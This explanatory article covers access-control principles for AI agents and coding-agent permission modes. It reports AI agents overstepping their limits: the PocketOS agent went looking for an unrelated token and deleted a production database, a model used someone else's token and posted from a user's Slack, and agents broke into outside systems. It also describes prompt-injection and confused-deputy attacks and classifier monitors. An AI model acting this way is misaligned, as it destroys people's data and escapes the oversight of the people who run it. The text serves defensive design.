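# Least privilege, need-to-know, purpose limitation, auditability and revocation as access principles for AI agents

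## The five principles and what a permission for an agent contains

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal someone has given it. Companies use agents to answer customers' complaints, repair software and search archives, and each of these jobs requires access to something such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Computer scientists, armed forces and privacy regulators worked out rules for how much access to give, and for how long, well before language models existed. Five of those rules apply directly to agents.

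Under least privilege, an agent holds only the permissions its current task requires. Under need-to-know, it sees only the information the task requires, even if its clearance would let it see more. Purpose limitation forbids using data or access given for a stated purpose in ways incompatible with that purpose. Auditability means someone else can later establish what the agent did, on whose authority and under which rule. Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it would otherwise end.

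### Tool calls, tokens and enforcement points

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop on a person's behalf. In one of its examples, a user wants an agent to find every mention of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened, and save the result in a text file. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so it produces structured text naming a tool and its arguments, such as a mail search and the words to look for. An ordinary program around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from, and the model then picks its next step.

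Each such request is a tool call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define it as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so looking up an address counts as much as a bank transfer. They want the decision about whether an agent may act to be made at this point, because this is when a plan that existed only as text starts to affect something else. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting tools to models.

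The mail server has to determine whether to answer. Usually the program that runs the agent presents a token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do certain things. The crudest kind, a fixed API key, works for anyone who has it, so the service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief. Tokens under OAuth, the standard behind the screens where a user lets an app see a calendar, also carry a scope, the set of operations and objects that the token covers. Scopes tend to be coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope like "files.read" does not specify which documents belong to the task, who may receive their contents, how many calls are reasonable, or whether access ends when the task does.

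A valid token does not settle whether a particular call should be allowed, so something has to check the call itself. The enforcement point is the place outside the model where a program makes this check and allows or refuses the call. It can be in the software that runs the agent, in a gateway between the agent and the service, or in the service. The check is outside the model because nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a rule, even if it often stays within its permissions when told to. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a guard is right 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can search for the 1 per cent of cases it gets wrong. They also say that choosing where to enforce a rule can be difficult, because some agents work a web browser by mouse clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is little help in controlling whether the agent submits an order.

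### Where the principles come from

The standard wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial for engineers of multi-user computers. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had listed five design principles in 1974, based on his work on Multics, an early multi-user system; the tutorial has eight. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is that an error or accident can then do only as much harm as the faulty program's permissions allow. A second reason, quoted less often, is that when few programs hold a privilege, an investigator has fewer to examine if someone misuses it.

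Two other principles on the same list make least privilege enforceable. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since that result can be out of date once someone changes the permission. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing what is allowed, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves something out of a list of permissions, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions lets the wrong person in, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

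Need-to-know is a military rule. A clearance for secret papers does not open every secret paper; the holder must also have a reason to see this one. Weissman, in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, had built the rule into a working computer by 1969, and four years later Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave it a mathematical form. Take a subject S, which is a running program that stands in for a user, and an object O, such as a file. S has a clearance f₁(S) and O a classification f₂(O), both on one scale from low to high. S also has a set of need-to-know categories f₃(S), for instance project numbers, and O has such a set f₄(O). S may have access to O only if

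f₁(S) ≥ f₂(O) and f₃(S) ⊇ f₄(O).

The second half requires S to have every category attached to O. An analyst with a top-secret clearance and the category "radar" therefore cannot open a merely secret file with the categories "radar" and "submarines".

In 1973, Bell and LaPadula proved by induction that if every access in the starting state meets the condition, the labels stay fixed, and the system adds only accesses that meet the condition, then no later state breaks it. They could relax the requirement for fixed labels only for changes that expand what a subject may access. Raising a clearance or giving a subject another category keeps the system secure, because every access that met the condition before still does. Taking a category away does not fit the proof, because the subject may have a file open that it no longer qualifies for. They suspected that such changes would raise "severe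 questions" about whether the resulting system was workable.

Purpose limitation comes from privacy policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set it out in two paragraphs of its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), and a 2013 revision kept the core principles. Under the first paragraph, whoever collects personal data should specify the purposes no later than the time of collection. They should then use the data only for those purposes or for others "not incompatible" with them, and specify each change of purpose when it occurs. Under the second, they should not disclose or use the data for anything else unless the person concerned consents or the law authorises it. The recommendation is not legally binding, but many countries have since adopted the idea in their data protection law.

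The classic text on auditability is *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), a standard for rating the security of computers, known as the Orange Book. Two of its six basic requirements are that the system identify each subject and that it keep audit information, protected from alteration, so that an investigator can trace actions affecting security to the responsible party. Saltzer and Schroeder had already explained why the information needs protection. A burglar who forces a filing cabinet leaves it broken, but a clever intruder in a computer can undo the damage and erase the stored traces of it. A companion guideline, *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, gives the objective as "individual accountability". Ten agents that share one account don't meet this objective, because nobody can tell from the log which of them acted.

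Revocation became a distinct problem with capability systems, a design of the 1960s and 1970s. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that gives whoever presents it access to an object. Checking a ticket is fast and simple, but withdrawing one is hard. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, Doe gives Smith a capability for a file, then remembers that the file contains something confidential. Smith may have stored copies of the capability anywhere or passed them on to people Doe has never heard of. Doe's only recourse is to destroy the file, which also takes it away from everyone who still has a good reason to use it.

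David Redell, a computer scientist, proposed the remedy they report, which is indirection. Doe gives Smith a ticket to an intermediate object that leads to the file, and gives every other user a ticket to a separate intermediate object. To cut Smith off, Doe destroys Smith's intermediate object. An access control list, which is a list of authorised users kept with the file, has the same effect. The system checks the list when someone asks for access, so Doe can cut a user off by removing their name. Neither method settles what to do about a user who is in the middle of a task. Letting the user finish may expose the data, but stopping them at once may ruin the work. Today's API keys are similar to the copied ticket, and finding out where a leaked key is in use poses the same problem that Doe faced.

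### Operations, information and use

Saltzer and Schroeder mention need-to-know as an example of least privilege, and in a broad sense it is one. For agents, it is useful to separate the two, with least privilege limiting operations and need-to-know limiting information. An agent that can only search a company's whole mail archive cannot send, change or delete anything, but it can read every letter about anyone's salary. An agent that is confined to one customer's file but allowed any operation there can see very little information, yet it can erase the entire file.

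Purpose limitation restricts how an agent's information is used after someone has rightly given it access, which least privilege and need-to-know do not cover. For example, an agent that traces a lost parcel has to read the delivery address. If the address later ends up on an advertising list, a check at the time of access could not have caught the misuse, because both the operation and the information were permitted when the agent read the address.

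Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They wrote that few computer systems could do this and that the mechanisms were incomplete. They described one such system, ADEPT, which labelled each new file with the highest classification among the data that went into it. These labels tracked how sensitive the data was, but not the purpose for which it could be used.

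### The permission as a record

A permission for an agent needs seven fields: who acts, for whom, which operation, on which object, for what purpose, under which conditions, and until when. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call similarly, as a chain of principals, an operation, a target, arguments, a delegated scope, a context in time, and evidence of where the request came from. (A principal is a person, organisation, program or agent whose authority a system can identify, limit and record.) Their notation describes the call itself. The permission record exists before the call, and the enforcement point checks the call against it.

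Least privilege determines the operation, the end date and most of the conditions, such as a ceiling on an amount. The end date is needed because a permission granted for a task is no longer justified once the task is over. Need-to-know determines the object, preferably in fine detail, such as a single order rather than the whole order database, or the delivery status without the card number. Purpose limitation determines the purpose. The first two fields, which name the agent and the person it acts for, limit nothing by themselves, but they identify whom the other fields apply to. Both are needed because an agent normally acts with authority that someone else has delegated to it. If a record names only the agent, a service can't tell from it whether the person behind the request had any right to make it.

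Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a permission record with no object specified should cover no objects, though many real systems treat a blank field as "all".

Purpose is the hardest field for a program to check. A program can tell whether two order numbers match, but it can't check a phrase like "settling a complaint" in the same way, and Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary that services could use to enforce the purposes people approve. Tying the purpose to something a program can look up, such as an open ticket in a complaints system, partly solves the problem. The program can then confirm that the complaint exists, but deciding whether the agent is really working on it still requires judgement.

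Auditability and revocation have no field of their own because they apply to the record as a whole. An auditor who looks at a tool call asks which permission allowed it, and each missing field leaves a question that nobody can answer later. For example, a log that includes the operation but not the purpose shows that the agent read an address, but not whether it should have. Shortening the list of objects in effect revokes one permission and issues a narrower one. For revocation to work, the enforcement point has to look up the record at every call, which is Redell's indirection again. If the agent carries the permission in a token that services accept without checking the record, revoking the permission has no effect until the token expires.

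### Four grades of permission

Filling in seven fields for every task is laborious, and a few standard grades cover most cases.

- **Read-only:** the agent can look at data but change nothing.
- **Propose-only:** the agent describes an action that only another principal can carry out.
- **Draft-write:** the agent writes to a holding area, such as an unsent message or a separate branch of a program's code, and another principal must release the result.
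- **Temporary access:** the permission ends by itself after a set time, a number of uses or a task.

The first three limit what an agent can do, while temporary access limits how long it can do it, so temporary access can be combined with any of them. An agent can have read-only access for an hour, or a right to draft that lapses after one message. The grades apply to individual permissions, so the same agent may well have read-only access to one system and propose-only access to another.

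Propose-only and draft-write both put a person or another principal between the agent and the effect. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single deception is enough to open the box. With a proposal, someone else performs the action using their own permissions, so the agent never needs a credential for it. When a draft is released, the agent's own work takes effect, including any errors, so the reviewer has to read the draft itself rather than a description of it.

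"Read-only" is the permission label most likely to mislead. The Department of Defense defined a read as an operation that results only in information passing from the object to the subject. By that definition, fetching a web page is not always a read, because an agent that puts a customer's name in the address it requests sends the name to whoever runs the site. Surapani and colleagues list the combination of a permitted read and a tool that transmits data among the main threats to agents. An agent with read-only access and an open internet connection has that combination.

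### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, an employee opens ticket 318, and the shop's software creates two grants. Each grant is a record by which the shop gives the agent a permission under stated conditions.

| Field | Set by | Grant to read | Grant to propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Identification | The refund agent | The refund agent |
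| For whom | Identification | The employee in charge of ticket 318 | The employee in charge of ticket 318 |
| Operation | Least privilege | Read | Propose a refund |
| Object | Need-to-know | Order 7042: items, price, delivery | Order 7042 |
| Purpose | Purpose limitation | Settle the complaint in ticket 318 | Settle the complaint in ticket 318 |
| Conditions | Least privilege | No card details | At most 50 euros in total; the employee approves |
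| Until when | Least privilege | Ticket 318 closes | Ticket 318 closes |

When the agent requests order 7042, the enforcement point finds a matching record and allows the call. Suppose the model then requests the customer's other orders, perhaps to see whether this person complains a lot. No record covers that call, so the enforcement point refuses it without anyone having had to foresee the request and forbid it.

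The agent then proposes a refund of 38 euros. The employee sees the proposal next to the order, gives approval (explicit consent to this one action) and makes the payment using their own access to the payment system. The enforcement point would have blocked a proposal for 80 euros before it reached anyone. The words "in total" also prevent the agent from making two proposals of 40 euros each, which are individually under the ceiling. Surapani and colleagues find that the lack of limits on what permitted calls add up to is one of the main gaps in existing systems.

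When the employee closes the ticket, both grants end. Any token the agent still holds stops working, provided the enforcement point checks the ticket's state at each call. But the order details the agent has already read remain in the text the model works from, and they carry over to ticket 319 if the shop continues the same session. To remove them, the shop has to clear that text.

### How agents differ from ordinary programs

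All of this would be good practice for any software, but an ordinary program is easier to fit with permissions because someone wrote it for a known job. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with apps on an Android phone. An app's developer picks its permissions from a fixed set, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to read, because the model chooses its steps while running. In their example, a browser agent is asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege would mean access to that issue, the right to write in its comment box, and nothing else on the site. Nobody could have drawn up that permission before the user typed the request, and if the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different one.

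The other difference is that text an agent reads can influence what it does next. This is often intended. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that it depends on a second issue and sensibly decide to read that too, and an agent has to follow a new tool's documentation to use the tool. Prompt injection exploits the same ability by placing text in material an agent reads, which the agent then treats as an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where text came from.

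An injection does the most harm when it exploits an older weakness, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program with wide authority into using it for them when they lack that authority themselves. For example, the complaint about the lamp might contain a line telling the shop's systems to refund 500 euros on some other order. An agent with a token for the shop's whole payment system might obey, and the payment service would accept the valid credential and pay. An agent with only the two grants for ticket 318 might still attempt the refund, but the call would match no record and fail.

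A cleverer customer would ask only for what the record allows. The complaint could lead the model to propose 50 euros for a lamp that arrived undamaged, and that call would match the grant in every field a program can check. Only the employee who reads the proposal might notice that the claim is false.

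## The PocketOS database deletion and the scope of credentials

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, to manage bookings, take payments and track vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took about nine seconds.

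The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token to carry out the deletion and found one for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, in a file unrelated to the job. A single request with that token deleted the production data and the backups stored with it.

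On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old, and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported.

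### A token for web addresses

The agent used a Railway token, not a key for Amazon's cloud as some retellings say. Crane identifies it as a Railway token, and so does Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both also reproduce the command, which sends the token and the instruction "volumeDelete" to Railway's own server, where an Amazon key would not have worked.

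Crane had made the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach a service, and did not know it could do anything else. The token specified almost none of the seven fields a permission needs. Crane knew its purpose but had not recorded it. The token allowed every operation that Railway's programming interface (API) offers, including deletion, on every object in the account. Anyone who found the file could use the token, and because it was long-lived, it still worked when the agent found it.

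Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning unlimited, and that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. Customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, and outside apps can use a separate OAuth route. Crane's token had account scope, the broadest available. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation screens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

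Crane was wrong that all Railway tokens are unlimited, because workspace and project tokens work only within a given workspace or project. But he seems to have been right that tokens were not restricted to particular operations. Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what a token can do within its workspace or project, except under OAuth, where the user grants "granular permissions". Outside OAuth, Railway does not appear to have offered a token that could only change domains.

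### What each change would have prevented

If the token had been limited to one operation, the agent would still have searched the files, found the token and sent the deletion request, but Railway would have refused it. The agent could still have used the token to remove PocketOS's production domains, making the service unreachable, but Crane could have restored the domains and no data would have been lost.

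Separate credentials for test and production would also have blocked the request, if the agent in staging could find only the staging ones. Narrowing the token to one environment might not have been enough. Custom domains usually belong to the production service, so a token for managing them has to work in production, where the database was. Keeping the production token away from staging work would still have protected the database.

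When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab settles whether the volume was shared. If the volume was shared, a staging credential with permission to delete volumes could have done the same damage.

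If the agent had been unable to read the token, it would have been stuck with its credential mismatch and might have had to ask Crane about it. This is need-to-know applied to credentials. A program outside the model can keep the token and attach it to permitted calls, so that the token never appears in any file or text the model can read. One forgotten copy, such as Crane's token, is enough to undo this protection. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread that sungkhum started among Railway's customers, one reply said people would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file, but many people do. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found exposed secrets, such as passwords and API keys, in 23 per cent of the code repositories it analysed.

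A delay before deletions became final would have let Crane undo what the agent did, though it would not have stopped the agent. Railway already had such a delay on its website, where customers had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, but deletions through the API were immediate and final. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out requests immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample. A delay does not help when nobody notices the deletion in time, or when an agent leaks data instead of deleting it.

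The fifth change is to store backups where the token cannot reach them. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them all. Crane wrote that such a copy does not protect against accidental deletion, one of the main reasons for having a backup. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. He does not say which copy the recovery used. Some copy evidently survived, but Crane did not know about it and could not restore it himself, so his customers worked for three days without three months of records. A backup out of the agent's reach protects the data, but to avoid such a delay, the owner also needs to know that the backup exists and be able to restore it without waiting for the provider.

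If only one of these five measures had been in place, the delay would probably have helped the most for the least effort. The credential changes require someone to know what each token can do and where every copy is, and Crane knew neither. The delay doesn't require that knowledge, and it works equally well when a person makes the mistake.

### Excess access from a role and from a network

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, an agent got too much access without any stray token. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption, according to a summary by the technology news site GeekWire. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and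 recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same report, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any tool or without one. It said the disruption affected one service, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the disruption. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. However, Fortune (2026) relayed reports that internal Amazon documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor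 in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting.

Amazon and the Financial Times largely agree about the access involved. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that Kiro was working with the engineer's permissions. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But it then made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the role alone should not have been enough. Kiro needed its own role, with narrower permissions than the engineer's. Searching the engineer's files for leftover tokens would not have prevented this deletion.

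In four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a misconfigured network gave Claude models internet access they were not meant to have, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

### How much granted access goes unused

Excess permissions like those on Crane's token are common. The best-known figures come from Microsoft, which sells software for trimming permissions. Its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) used risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90 per cent of identities (accounts of people and programs) were using less than 5 per cent of the permissions they held. The *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) used more than 500 assessments and found that the share of permissions in use had fallen to 1 per cent. More than 60 per cent of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90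 days. The 2024 report gives 2 per cent overall and 3 per cent for programs. It classes half of all permissions as high-risk, meaning misuse could leak data or interrupt a service.

The organisations behind these percentages were ones whose permissions Microsoft had assessed or whose clouds its product monitored, so they may not be typical. The percentages are also low partly because of how cloud platforms work. The big platforms offer more than 40,000 permissions between them, and in the 2023 report over half of identities had access to all permissions and resources. An administrator who held all 40,000 and used as many as 400 would still be using only 1 per cent. An unused permission may still be necessary, such as the right to restore a backup, so the percentages don't show that a company could cancel 99 per cent of its permissions. The safer reading is that an account's permissions are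 a poor guide to what its owner does with it.

Until recently, the main worry about an unneeded permission was that an attacker might take over the account. People rarely use a permission they don't know they have, and Crane would probably never have deleted a volume with his domain token. But an agent that is stuck may try any credential it finds, so it can use a permission everyone has forgotten.

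### Would a better model have prevented it?

Someone could reply that PocketOS needed a model with better judgement and that the breadth of the token was incidental. The token alone did not cause the deletion. Crane had not asked for one, and a careful engineer who found the same token would have checked with him first.

There is good evidence that the model's judgement was poor. Anthropic had seen the same tendency before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, which reports on its testing, describes a trial in which the model had to submit code to GitHub but was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for and found a misplaced access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. In another case it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted in a public channel from the user's account. The PocketOS agent also had a rule against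 running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. A request to Railway is not a git command (git tracks versions of code), but whoever wrote the rule can hardly have meant to allow the agent to delete a database.

A better model would not necessarily have prevented the deletion. Crane was already paying for Anthropic's flagship, Opus 4.6, and that model deleted the database. In Anthropic's tests on more than a hundred coding scenarios, where the risky actions included wiping data volumes, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor. But in separate tests, where it had to use a graphical interface to do an impossible task, it was more likely than earlier models to use unapproved workarounds, even when its instructions discouraged them.

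*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for. In one of its 500 scenarios, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that holds some junk and the only copy of the production passwords. Deleting the passwords counts as overstepping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs inside the coding tool Claude Code, but in only 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Switching models within the same tool changed the rate by at most 15.9 percentage points, so the tool mattered more than the model in this experiment.

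Even 1.1 per cent is a lot for a company that uses agents all day. If each task carries an independent chance p of overstepping, the chance of at least one overstep in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.011, this passes one half at 63 tasks and reaches 67 per cent at 100. The risk should be lower in everyday work, because Qu and colleagues built every scenario around a temptation. The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark designed to provoke such behaviour, in which agents took unauthorised actions on about one in five harmless tasks. The problem persists in newer agents. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, published in October 2026, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks.

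Better judgement makes an agent less likely to overstep, and narrower permissions limit the damage if it does. PocketOS needed both, but the permissions were the only part Crane and Railway could have changed themselves.

As with the false claim about the lamp, a call can be allowed by a narrow permission and still be wrong. If the agent's token could have changed only domains, the agent might have tried to fix its credential mismatch by removing a domain that customers were using, and Railway would have accepted the request.

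## Permission modes in coding agents

In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the tool that stops to ask before continuing overstepped far less often than Claude Code did. When a coding agent stops to ask depends mainly on its permission mode, a setting that determines which actions it can take without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have modes that range from letting the agent only read files without asking to letting it run anything. During 2026 both companies also began to let a second model approve actions in the user's place, and Anthropic has made that the normal way to work.

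### What each mode allows

The table lists what an agent may do in each mode without a person's approval, based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The project folder, which OpenAI calls the workspace, is where the user starts the agent. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around running programs. The second model is called the classifier in Claude Code and the reviewer in Codex.

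| Mode | Read | Change | Run | Reach on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Plan | Files in the project folder | Nothing until the user approves the plan | Read-only commands, and others the classifier approves | Through commands the classifier approves |
| Codex, Read-only | Files | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first |
| Claude Code, Manual | Files in the project folder | Asks first | Read-only commands | Asks first |
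| Claude Code, Accept edits | Files in the project folder | Files in the project folder | Also basic file commands, such as copy, move and delete | Asks first |
| Codex, Ask for approval | Files | Files in the workspace | Commands inside the sandbox | Asks first |
| Claude Code, Auto | Files anywhere, after one question about other folders | Files in the project folder; elsewhere if the classifier approves | What the classifier approves | What the classifier approves |
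| Codex, Auto-review | Files | Files in the workspace; elsewhere if the reviewer approves | Commands inside the sandbox; others if the reviewer approves | What the reviewer approves |
| Claude Code, Don't ask | Files in the project folder | Only what a rule allows | Read-only commands and what a rule allows | Only what a rule allows |
| Claude Code, Bypass permissions | Anything | Almost anything | Almost anything | Anything |
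| Codex, Full access | Anything | Anything | Anything | Anything |

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. By late November Anthropic had extended it to interactive sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended still start in Manual mode, where a call that needs approval fails if nobody has arranged for one. OpenAI has been more cautious. It recommends Ask for approval for most tasks, and users of its desktop app have to enable Auto-review and Full access in the settings before they can choose them. Switching is easier on the command line, where an option added in August hands approvals to the reviewer without any change to the configuration file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

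None of these modes is quite propose-only. In plan mode, the agent explores, writes a plan and waits for the user's approval, then carries out the plan itself. A stricter design leaves execution to a separate program. Accept edits mode comes close to draft-write if the agent works on its own branch, because the user can read the changes before merging them. In a folder whose files go live as soon as they are saved, accept edits mode gives the agent ordinary write access.

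Even in the project folder, accept edits mode does not cover the agent's own settings, Git's internal records, or the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal. Codex keeps Git's records and its own settings read-only by default. An agent that could freely edit its own permission file could give itself any permission the file can grant.

### Rules, and how long an approval lasts

Users can add rules that allow a tool call, refuse it or require a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If an administrator denies all commands for Amazon's cloud and a developer allows one harmless command that lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses the listing.

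Roughly, the mode decides what happens to a call that no rule covers. Manual mode prompts the user for a decision, auto mode sends the call to the classifier, and bypass mode runs it. Don't ask mode blocks it, so it is the one that follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Anthropic suggests this mode for automated testing, where a team knows in advance which commands the agent needs.

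Codex treats files differently. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, a beta feature, a rule for a more specific path overrides a rule for a broader one, and a denial wins only when two rules name the same path. A user can therefore block the whole Documents folder but allow one project inside it, which Claude Code's rule order would not permit. OpenAI's method makes it easy to start from no access and add what a task needs, while Anthropic's ensures that a narrower rule can't lift an administrator's ban. For network addresses, a denial always overrides an allow rule in OpenAI's system too.

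In both products, a program outside the model applies the rules. An instruction in the conversation is weaker. If a user of auto mode writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block the agent from uploading its changes. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

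In Claude Code, how long an approval lasts depends on which option the user chooses. A plain "yes" covers one call, while permission to edit files can last until the session ends. For a shell command, "don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to every future session in that repository. The rule can be broader than the command shown, so someone who approves one run of a project's tests may save a rule that allows the test command with any text after it. The same prompt can also offer to approve the command and switch the whole session to auto mode. After a plan, the first option normally approves it and starts auto mode, so one answer authorizes everything the agent then does to carry out the plan, subject to the classifier.

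Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish a grant, which delegates some of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant. "Don't ask again" expands the grant, though it looks almost the same as "yes". Claude Code checks the saved rule at every call, but the rule reflects only what someone judged acceptable when they chose that option.

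### Sandboxes and prompts

A permission prompt lets a user approve or reject an action, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach if it runs. On macOS, for instance, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, a built-in system that blocks file and network operations outside set limits. It uses similar mechanisms on Linux and Windows. By default, commands can write only in the workspace and temporary folders, and they have no network access. With these limits, the request that deleted PocketOS's database would have failed unless somebody approved it.

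A sandbox's limits apply to any program a command starts, even if the command is misread. Rules about commands match text, so they depend on the command being read correctly. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program and recommends a sandbox where a restriction has to hold.

A sandbox permits any action within its limits, whether useful or disastrous, so a sandboxed command can still delete the project folder. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring and many jobs need network access.

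A well-fitted sandbox removes most of an agent's reasons to ask for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review, and 720 needed approval to leave it. That is 93 per cent fewer prompts than a tool that asks about every action would produce. The real reduction is smaller, because even a tool without a sandbox usually lets an agent read files without asking.

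Codex runs the agent in a sandbox and asks for approval when the agent wants to act outside it. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as an additional layer of defence, but auto mode does not require it. If the classifier in auto mode wrongly approves a command and no sandbox is in use, the command can reach whatever the user's own account can reach. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex restricts access further. Passwords and keys are available while a setup program installs the software, and the system removes them before the agent starts.

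### What an approval rate shows about attention

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August the figure in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97 per cent. A developer who gets 200 prompts a day would refuse 14 at the March rate and 6 at the August rate. Spending half a minute reading each prompt would take an hour and forty minutes a day.

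Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may, but the rate cannot show it. Let b be the share of prompts that someone ought to refuse, d the share of those that the user does refuse, and f the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses anyway. The overall refusal rate is

r = b·d + (1 − b)·f.

A refusal rate of 3 per cent could come from a user who reads every prompt and refuses exactly the 3 per cent that deserve it (b = 0.03, d = 1, f = 0), or from one who never reads and refuses 3 per cent at random (d = f = 0.03, for any b). Attention shows in the difference between d and f, which can't be calculated from the approval rate alone. Codex's reviewer, for example, processes every request in full, yet it approves about 99 per cent of them, a higher share than people approve in Claude Code.

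To measure d, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode let through, so adding a tester as a second check after the classifier would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

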